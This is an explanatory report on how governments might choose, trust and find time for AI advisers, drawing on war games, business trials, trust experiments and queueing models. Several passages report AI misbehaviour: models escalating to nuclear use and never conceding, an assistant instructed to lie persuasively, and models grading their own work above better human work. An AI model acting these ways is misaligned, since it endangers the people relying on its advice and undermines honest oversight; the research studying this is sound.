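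The table shows how far, on average, each model's predictions were from its opponents' actual moves, and how often it beat the other two models.

| Model | Average prediction error | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 85 points | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 97 points | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 149 points | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

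GPT-5.2 predicted its opponents almost as accurately as Claude did, but lost every game that had no deadline. It tended to underestimate their aggression and responded with restraint, which they learned to exploit. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end and often defeated opponents that had predicted restraint.

A leader who judged the models only by the games without a deadline would have chosen Claude, while one who looked only at the games with a deadline would have chosen GPT-5.2. Twelve games per model are too few to settle which is better, and only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else about those scenarios may explain part of the reversal. But a government would face the same problem with real records, since even a long record from ordinary diplomacy might not show which adviser to trust when two days remain to decide.

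Winning is also a questionable measure of good advice. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64 per cent. Many leaders would prefer an adviser that lost some territory but kept the crisis conventional, so they would have to decide what they wanted from an adviser before they could use any record to choose the best one. The models also played against each other rather than advising a person, and Payne did not compare them with human players in the same games.

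In about 650 moves, none of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. Payne suggests that their training may have made giving way harder to learn than escalating, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. If three AI advisers all told a president not to concede, the president should therefore not treat this as three independent opinions.

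An older experiment found much larger differences between models judging identical situations. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked five models to imagine leading a nuclear power with troops massed on a neighbour's border, and to rate from 0 to 100 whether they would order an invasion. Chupilkin varied seven details, such as expected deaths and support at home, to make 128 versions of the scenario, and ran each one 100 times. The average rating ranged from 2.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 39.1 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

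GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, averaged 32.7, so the developer's name would have been a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Goldman argued that novices who have verified an expert can reasonably extend some trust to the people that expert trained. These results are a reason for caution about extending trust in the same way between AI models from the same developer. All five models are now obsolete, and their successors may differ less.

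Disagreement between models can still be useful to a leader. It shows that the answer is less obvious than any single adviser made it seem, and it may reveal an assumption the leader can judge, such as how much the public would support a war. But if the models disagree about something technical, the leader is again a novice choosing between experts.

### The same advice in stronger and weaker businesses

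Decision-makers still need judgement after choosing a good adviser, because many of its suggestions may suit some situations and not others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half of them, chosen at random, got an AI assistant on WhatsApp built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others got a standard business guide. The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and the average owner who had it received nearly two dozen in all.

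The assistant had no clear effect on revenue and profit overall. But businesses that had been doing better than the median before the experiment did about 15 per cent better than similar businesses that had only the guide, while those below the median did about 8 per cent worse. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, puts the loss at nearly 10 per cent and says more cautiously that the stronger businesses "may have benefited". The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the margin of error for the gain includes zero.

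Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Owners of weaker businesses were more likely to follow generic tips, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could reduce their income or raise their costs. Owners of stronger ones chose suggestions that suited their circumstances. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes a cybercafe owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

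The researchers conclude that owners of stronger businesses had better judgement. This is plausible and fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that people need prior knowledge to use new information. However, the experiment randomised who received the assistant, not which suggestions owners followed, so it tests this explanation only indirectly. Owners of stronger businesses may also have had more money to spend on changes that suited them. An earlier draft by Otis and colleagues attributed the difference to owners of weaker businesses asking for help with harder problems, but they later dropped that explanation.

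Nobody had published a replication by late 2026. AEA RCT Registry's *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* describes a similar trial of AI mentoring that will run until the end of 2027. Innovations for Poverty Action expects results in 2027 from a trial with a chatbot that answers business owners' spoken questions in Kiswahili. A related experiment, *Mapping AI into Production*, showed some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and those startups found 44 per cent more uses for it than the others. The result suggests people can learn where AI is helpful, but it doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad.

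The Kenyan trial took place in 2023, and 80 per cent of the participants had never used generative AI. A newer assistant could analyse a business's accounts, discard unsuitable suggestions and recommend one course of action, which would leave the owner with less to judge. To do this, it would need as much information about the business as the owner has. An AI adviser to a government would similarly need information about which policies a coalition partner would veto or which agency was overstretched, and officials might not have written this down.

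In the meantime, people with relevant experience can help users choose. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access". He also said there is some evidence that human coaches can supply that expertise. For a minister, the equivalent would be a civil servant who knows the policy area well enough to say which of twenty suggestions would fail.

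### Testing advisers on an organisation's own work

An organisation with such experts can also use them to choose between AI advisers. In Hong's November 2026 test at Epoch AI, staff graded the models' work by hand. Every model fell short of the standard for employees, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly the same score on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but when they were graded on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. A manager who relied on the index would have thought it made no difference which model the group used.

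The graders also found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings. These weaknesses would matter in strategic advice, and an official who had never done such research might easily overlook them, because a report that leaves out the main finding can still look complete.

A ministry could run a similar test with old policy questions that its experts have already studied in depth. This would be much quicker than waiting to see how decisions turn out. However, it would measure how closely an adviser meets the experts' standards, which may be wrong. It would also work poorly for advice better than anything the experts could produce, since they might mark down a correct but unfamiliar idea.

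Using an AI to grade the answers would save time, but the models in Epoch's test rated their own output above better human work. The ministry would still need people who could recognise a good analysis. If it had stopped doing its own analysis years earlier, it might have no suitable test questions and no one able to grade the answers.

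## Do officials trust AI advice too much or too little?

Officials who have found an adviser worth listening to still have to decide how far its advice should change their minds. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a finance minister expects a new tax to raise £10 billion a year. An AI adviser estimates £6 billion, and the minister settles on £9 billion. The weight of advice is (9 − 10) / (6 − 10), or 0.25, because the minister moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate. The weight would be 0 if the minister had ignored the advice and 1 if the minister had adopted it completely.

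Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the minister and the adviser are. If their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is the minister's variance divided by the sum of both variances, the same rule Vivalt and Coville used for combining an old belief with a new study. If the minister's estimates are typically off by £2 billion, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, for an adviser who is typically off by £1 billion, and 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.2, for one who is typically off by £4 billion. The table shows the typical error of the minister's final estimate, in billions of pounds.

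| Weight of advice | Adviser typically off by £1 billion | Adviser typically off by £4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Calibrated trust means relying on an adviser as much as its reliability warrants. A minister who always moved a quarter of the way toward the advice would do well with the worse adviser, but would get less than half of the improvement available from the better one. A minister who always adopted the advice in full would do almost as well as possible with the better adviser, but would double the error with the worse one.

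The formula only works for numbers. For choices such as whether to sign a treaty, researchers usually count how often people switch to the adviser's answer.

### Mistakes in both directions

Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The Patriot air defence missile's automatic identification system failed, and its operators were used to relying on the automatic settings. Automation bias can also mean failing to act because a machine gave no warning. A government that relied on AI to spot threats might overlook one that the AI had not flagged.

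Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's recommendation when one would accept it from an equally good human. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They might have rejected the same report from a colleague, so the case shows that ignoring a machine can be dangerous but is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion.

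The same official can trust AI advice too much in some cases and too little in others. An official who follows half of an AI adviser's good recommendations and half of its bad ones trusts it moderately, but can't tell good advice from bad. The most useful measure is therefore the difference between how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

A more accurate adviser can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine may still lead to fewer mistakes overall. Someone who follows every recommendation from an adviser that is right 99 per cent of the time goes wrong in 1 per cent of cases, while someone who catches half the mistakes of an adviser that is right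 80 per cent of the time goes wrong in 10 per cent. But failing to check the more accurate adviser could do great harm if one of its rare mistakes was about whether to go to war.

### Identifying aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy, which they could usually tell from its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

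Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, chosen at random, so it contradicted about half of all answers. Participants therefore switched to the advice in a little under half of the cases where it contradicted their answer.

How often people changed their answers on an AI's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated that people at the bottom of it switched 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent further up the index and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people who know just enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

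Some of the advice was right, so switching less often was not necessarily better. But people who knew more about AI seemed to switch at better moments. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of consequential switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of the 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated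 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent, after allowing for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and skill in the practice rounds.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of all rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate aversion. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so the figures would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so their total seems to include many rounds in which participants had already given the right answer. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own answers.

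The cadets' response to the descriptions is better evidence of calibrated trust. They switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Neither group distinguished much between AI and human advisers.

The cadets may have done better because of their training, but there are other possible explanations. They were already better at the task, answering 77 per cent correctly in practice compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. They also took part three years later, after ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI errors. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but could not separate the effect of military training from the effect of taking part later. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026)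 that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets are years away from advising a president, but in *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers. They were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its generals and admirals. In the October 2023 survey, each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the US Army used in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine details in the descriptions, such as the technology's precision. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1.

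| Detail | Less trusted version | More trusted version |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Human control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared with a human: 0.68 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. The highest number of deaths reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, almost three times the difference in trust between moderate and maximum precision. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. It made no clear difference whether China, Russia or an American ally used the same technology.

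In their ratings, these officers did not trust AI blindly. But the ratings may partly measure approval instead of trust, because someone can believe that a weapon will work as promised and still object to how many civilians it kills. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, that is not calibrated trust, which would rise with the AI's reliability.

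Lushenko argues that the results apply to strategic decisions because officers probably hold AI to similar standards at every level of war. This is a large extrapolation, since the scenarios described military technology in use and told officers how many people had died, whereas a president who asks an AI whether to start a war can't know the death toll in advance. The officers also never received any advice, so the survey doesn't show what they would do with it.

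### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a decision closer to a real one. Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross reconstructed an AI system that recommends military targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either the AI system or human intelligence officers.

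*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes experimental research in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from humans rather than AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Legal scholars often assume that soldiers will simply approve whatever a machine recommends, and these results are the most direct experimental evidence against that assumption.

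The experiments show that participants treated humans and AI differently, but they don't show which of the two participants trusted to the right degree. If the intelligence from humans was less reliable than participants thought, they may have trusted humans too much rather than AI too little. Reluctance to approve strikes that would kill many civilians may also be good judgement.

A reader of Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026) pointed out an apparent conflict with reports from the war in Gaza that some operators approved targets from Israel's Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. The reader also suggested that participants might have behaved more carefully because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen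 to accept. If so, the soldiers' trust in AI may have mattered less than their superiors' rules.

Other military research suggests that people may disregard an AI completely. In a project published by the Australian Army Research Centre, participants made moral decisions about lethal force in realistic battlefield simulations. The researchers noted that most of their colleagues assume people will give an AI's data at least some consideration, but their results suggested that people may not always do so.

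### Experts, stereotypes and beliefs about AI

People who know a subject may be especially reluctant to take advice on it. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on an algorithm's advice less than the public did. This would have been reasonable if they had been more accurate than the algorithm, but it made their forecasts less accurate.

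Officials may also trust an adviser only when they like what it tells them. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested in the Netherlands for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In one experiment, participants more often followed advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system had made the civil servants more careful. They found no automation bias in either set of participants.

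Since the source of the advice made little difference, selective adherence seems to be a general human weakness that AI advice does not remove. It might also affect how officials use strategic advice. A minister who already distrusts a rival state may accept an AI's warning about that state without question but demand much more evidence before accepting that the state wants peace. The minister's average level of trust across both cases could still look reasonable.

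General beliefs about AI may also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) used a crisis simulation to study how security and emergency professionals' views of technology affect their decisions. According to Whyte's department, the VCU Wilder School, most of the almost 700 participants thought AI could enhance human abilities. The small group who believed it could eventually replace their profession and human expertise altogether reacted recklessly to an AI-based threat, pressing ahead despite the risks.

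The participants were responding to a threat that involved AI, so the simulation doesn't directly show how they would treat an AI adviser. Whyte also did not assign their beliefs at random, so people who expect AI to replace them may differ in other ways, such as their appetite for risk. Still, the simulation suggests that an average can hide a minority who behave very differently, and in a government one person from that minority might be in charge.

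### Trust without feedback

The military experiments mostly used short recommendations, but people now usually get AI advice in conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn from a series of conversations how far to trust an assistant. American undergraduates answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model. Jones and colleagues secretly told the model which answers to defend. In the first four discussions, it defended the right answer every time for some students and a wrong answer every time for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

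The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| The one the student had answered correctly with most confidence | Yes | 67% | 21% |
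| The one the student had answered correctly with most confidence | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted the reliable assistant much more than the unreliable one. Without that feedback, the assistant's past accuracy made no clear difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance. Trust started high rather than building up gradually, and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes.

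Even a good record can lead people to trust an adviser too much. In the experiment with questions that students had answered confidently and correctly, the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong, yet two-thirds of the students who had seen it get four questions right gave up their own correct answer. Some deference was reasonable, because the assistant had a perfect record on hard questions. But four questions are a very short record on which to abandon a belief, and these students had been 95 per cent confident on average.

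Students were somewhat better at detecting bad advice on subjects they thought they understood, which fits the theory of absorptive capacity. On the first question, which they had answered with high confidence and before the assistant had a track record, they sided with the assistant in 84 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. On final questions that they were unsure about, they sided with it just as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

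Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so it was not set up to be an honest adviser. The stakes were also low, and the main experiments used undergraduates. The results still matter for honest advisers, because people who trust reliable and unreliable assistants equally are not basing their trust on reliability. Governments rarely get prompt feedback on strategic advice, so they are in a similar position to the students who never learned the right answers.

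### Moving part of the way

When people can't look up a correct answer, they may compromise between their own judgment and the AI's advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 South Korean employees who must choose the investments in their workplace pensions. In spring 2024, they divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products and could earn a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could revise their own.

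Choi and colleagues used two recommendations that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had produced from the same information. One was considerably riskier than the other. Each participant saw only one, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it.

About 81 per cent of participants revised their portfolios. Of those, 95 per cent moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the suggested change. That is a weight of advice of roughly 0.5, although Choi and colleagues had to adapt the measure to a choice among eleven products. Across all participants, the final portfolios reflected about 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations.

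Moving halfway towards an adviser's recommendation is sensible if the adviser's judgement is about as good as yours. But participants had little basis for judging that, and they moved towards whichever portfolio they were shown. Those shown the riskier portfolio took more risk, with no detectable improvement in their expected return relative to that risk. A short explanation of the recommendation did not measurably change how far people moved.

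Participants who wrongly believed their own portfolio was better than the recommendation revised it as much as the others did, but less of the change was in the recommended direction. Choi and colleagues asked participants about these beliefs after they had decided, so the answers may partly be rationalisations. A government could likewise respond to advice by visibly changing its plan in ways that have little to do with what the adviser proposed.

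If ministers behaved like these employees, they would often adopt half of an AI's strategic advice. That may be reasonable for a budget but dangerous for a plan whose parts depend on each other. If a government accepted an AI's proposal to cut its nuclear arsenal but rejected the inspections that made the cut safe, it could end up worse off than if it had ignored the advice completely.

### Why the results conflict

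The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Shereshevsky and colleagues compared trust in AI with trust in humans, Kahn and colleagues counted switches to right and wrong answers, and Lushenko asked for ratings. People can prefer human advice and still follow an AI too often when it is wrong, so algorithm aversion in one experiment is compatible with overreliance in another.

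The situations also differed in ways that plausibly affect trust. The evidence is strongest where researchers varied one of these factors within a single experiment.

**Stakes.** Israeli soldiers preferred human intelligence most strongly when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Officers in Lushenko's study likewise trusted AI somewhat more for gathering intelligence than for carrying out strikes. If this caution extends to politics, leaders may be most reluctant to use AI for high-stakes decisions, where better advice would help most.

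**Confidence and expertise.** In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who had failed every practice round switched to the AI's answer over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. In Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback, assistants persuaded about 90 per cent of students on questions they were unsure about but fewer than half on their most confident correct answers. The gap is very large, though the two figures come from separate experiments with different students. Confidence helps if it reflects real knowledge, but an expert who is right more often than other people may still be less accurate than the AI, as Logg and colleagues' forecasters were.

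*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. The students mostly chose AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Those with less trust in other people chose AI more often. The sample was small, and the students only imagined asking for help. Strategic advice combines factual and moral questions, so a minister might accept an AI's estimate of how many people a policy would harm but reject its recommendation. The result also suggests that a leader who distrusts the civil service could turn to AI for that reason, whether or not the AI gives good advice.

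**The interface.** Jones and colleagues randomly assigned some students to a conversation with an assistant and others to a single message stating an answer. The conversation persuaded 42 per cent to give up a correct answer, and the single message 17 per cent. The Israeli soldiers no longer preferred human intelligence when they received more information about the target, while a brief, general account of the portfolio's logic had no clear effect on employees in the pension experiment. The difference in content may explain the different results. More information does not necessarily improve judgement, as Jones and colleagues' students could question the assistant at length and were still easy to mislead.

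**Experience with AI.** Horowitz and Kahn's curve implies that governments might trust AI too much soon after adopting it and become more careful later. But they compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they gained experience. Their survey also took place in 2022, when AI systems were far weaker. Experienced users had good reasons for caution then that may no longer apply, and habits of distrust could now lead them to reject advice they should follow.

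A minister consulting an AI would face several of these conditions at once. The high stakes would encourage caution, but the conversation would be persuasive and the minister might know little about the technical subject, which would encourage deference. The experiments do not show how these influences combine. Ministers might trust the AI too much on technical details they can't check and too little on conclusions that conflict with their political instincts.

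### Testing ministers with real advice

None of these experiments tested serving ministers. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, would identify aircraft. That is a good defence of their experiment, but it is also a reason not to apply its numbers to cabinets. Ministers also hear from colleagues and officials before they decide, and have to defend their decisions in public. A cabinet colleague might catch a mistake that a student alone at a computer would miss, or might persuade the minister to ignore good advice.

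The advice was also much simpler than strategic advice. Participants identified an aircraft, judged a strike, answered a question with two options or divided money among products. An AI adviser might suggest a course of action that nobody had considered, so researchers couldn't measure how far the advice moved people from a first estimate. They would have to look at whether people understood the proposal, which objections people raised and which parts they adopted.

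Participants also didn't use the AI models of late 2026. The adviser in the aircraft experiments was only a label that Horowitz and Kahn attached to a recommendation, the pension advice came from 2024 models, and Jones and colleagues ran their first experiment with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Results from experiments with labels may stay relevant for longer, because they measure attitudes rather than the quality of a particular system, but attitudes have probably changed too. Better models would give people better reasons to trust them, but they might also give more convincing explanations for mistaken advice.

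Researchers could run a more relevant experiment by giving former ministers and senior officials old policy problems that specialists had already studied in depth, and letting them question a current AI model for an hour. For a randomly chosen half of the problems, the specialists would plant a serious flaw in the advice. If participants adopted 70 per cent of the sound proposals and 50 per cent of the flawed ones, about 90 cases of each kind would be enough to detect the difference, according to the formula for comparing two advisers' track records. Thirty participants could provide these cases by working on six problems each, though somewhat more participants would be needed if each person's decisions tended to be similar.

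## How much advice can leaders handle when events speed up?

A minister who spends an hour questioning an AI adviser about one problem has an hour less for others. Officials who can judge AI advice, and trust it to the right degree, may still have no time for it. Herbert Simon described the difficulty in a 1971 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and that most of the burden falls on readers. An AI may write a report in a minute for a few pence, but a minister may still need an hour to read it.

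### One issue at a time

Governments had too much information long before AI. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes how agencies, lobbyists and think tanks bombard policymakers in Washington with information. A group that withheld its information would leave policymakers relying on its rivals' version. Specialists in different parts of government can work on many issues at once, but national leaders take up only a few. A warning that would get a response in a quiet month may get none in a busy one. Policy on the neglected issues gradually falls out of date, and when leaders can no longer ignore a problem, they make a large correction.

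In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) looked for this pattern in yearly changes to US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. They found many more tiny changes and many more huge ones than in a bell curve. If leaders had weighed many signs of trouble evenly and adjusted spending to match, the changes would have roughly formed a bell curve, because the sum of many separate influences tends towards one. Other researchers have found the same excess of tiny and huge changes in British, German and Danish budgets.

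Jones and Baumgartner then simulated a government that follows five invented indicators. They used a statistic called kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve, to measure how common extreme responses were. When all five indicators had equal weight, the kurtosis was 2.94. When one indicator carried 80 per cent of the weight and the others 5 per cent each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

The simulation shows that lopsided attention could cause such lurches, but not that it did. A war can justify both a huge change in one budget and most of a government's attention. Rules that make policies hard to change can also hold back small corrections until the pressure for a big one is overwhelming. Whatever the cause, long gaps between reviews become more dangerous when events speed up. If a cabinet reviews a topic every two years and technology advances ten times as fast as before, twenty years' worth of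 change at the old pace builds up between reviews.

### A cabinet with a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of what happens as more questions reach a government. Suppose a cabinet can settle ten major questions a week on average. It takes them one at a time, questions arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest model, the mean time from a question's arrival to a decision, in weeks, is

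mean time = 1 / (questions settled per week − questions arriving per week)

| Questions arriving per week | Mean time to a decision | Average number undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When the number of questions rises from 8 a week to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, decisions take four times as long. Questions sometimes arrive in bunches, and a cabinet that is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up. It also can't save the free hours of a quiet week for a crowded one. A government could therefore seem to be coping well shortly before long delays begin.

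Delays also depend on how much the questions vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula to study teams that check the work of AI:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × s

Here ρ is the share of the team's time that the work takes up, s is the average time per task, and c² measures how much that time varies, calculated as the variance divided by the square of the average. The table assumes c² is 1. If every question took the same time, c² would be 0, and the cabinet with 9.5 arrivals a week would need about one week per decision instead of two.

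AI can therefore shorten the average task and still lengthen the wait. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI. Most AI drafts need only half an hour of checking, but errors slip through in 15 per cent of drafts and cause a lot of work later. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, AI cuts the wait from about five hours to three, because the time saved on each task matters more when a team is nearly overwhelmed. These figures are invented, but they show why a government should count the time it spends repairing mistakes before it concludes that AI has saved ministers time.

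A longer queue also gives people a reason to check less. In the model, a sensible reviewer skips drafts whose risk of error is below some cut-off, and raises the cut-off when other work is waiting. In another invented example, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, so the reviewer raises the cut-off from an 11 per cent chance of error to 33 per cent. A given draft is then less likely to be checked, even though drafts are getting worse overall. But the cut-off is lower when a missed error would do more harm, so ministers would still have good reason to check a treaty closely.

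### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days in 1962, would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that if the Americans had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

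AI could speed up part of such a decision. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much this helps:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p / f)

In this formula, p is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, and f is how many times faster that part becomes. If analysis takes 80 per cent of the time needed to reach a decision and AI makes it instant, the other 20 per cent still takes as long as before, so decisions come five times faster. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, decisions come only 3.6 times faster.

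Neither is enough when challenges come ten times faster. If analysis had taken up 80 per cent of the missile crisis, making it instant would still have left 62 hours of discussion and negotiation, twice the length of the accelerated crisis. Instant analysis would be enough only if analysis had taken up at least 90 per cent of the original time. Otherwise, people would have to talk and negotiate faster too.

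Leaders might be able to decide faster, since some of the time people spend on a decision is probably wasted. But some delay is useful. Simon's father taught him the rule "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", which gives people time to find the flaw in an argument. Ministers could likewise wait a night before acting on a persuasive AI's advice. In a crisis moving ten times as fast, though, as much would happen in that one night as happened in ten nights before.

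Speeding up decisions also doesn't necessarily let leaders make more of them. If civil servants analyse each question before it reaches the cabinet, instant analysis gets the question to ministers sooner, but ministers still settle only ten a week. Their capacity would rise to 50 a week only if analysis took up 80 per cent of their own time and AI took over all of it. Even that would not be enough if the number of questions arriving rose tenfold, from 8 a week to 80.

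*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as a rule for institutions that review AI output. The number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. A cabinet with 80 questions and time for 10 could give each question an eighth of the attention it needs, or ignore 70 of them. If this went on for long, its oversight would be mostly nominal.

### Delegating, sorting and deciding in advance

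A tenfold speed-up in technology might not bring a cabinet 80 questions a week, because many inventions need no decision from ministers and one good law can settle dozens of later cases. Both calculations also treat a government as a single group that handles every question in the same way, when real governments have other options.

Leaders can delegate. If the cabinet passed 72 of the 80 questions to individual ministers, agencies or local governments, it would again have 8 a week to decide, and each would get a decision in half a week. But the others also have limited time, and the government would need the equivalent of several more cabinets to handle the extra work. It would also have to make sure their decisions didn't conflict. An agency could license a new technology and wreck a treaty the foreign ministry was negotiating to ban it. A government could instead delegate decisions to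 AI, but people would then no longer be making them.

Sorting questions by importance lets an overloaded cabinet still decide the most urgent ones quickly. Suppose 5 of the 80 are urgent and ministers drop everything else when one arrives. Urgent questions then wait only behind other urgent ones, so the mean time to a decision is 1 / (10 − 5), or a fifth of a week. The cabinet has time for only five of the other 75, so most of them never get a decision. That is acceptable if they are unimportant, but somebody has to judge their importance before the cabinet has looked at them. A new technology can also seem unimportant when it would be easiest to control.

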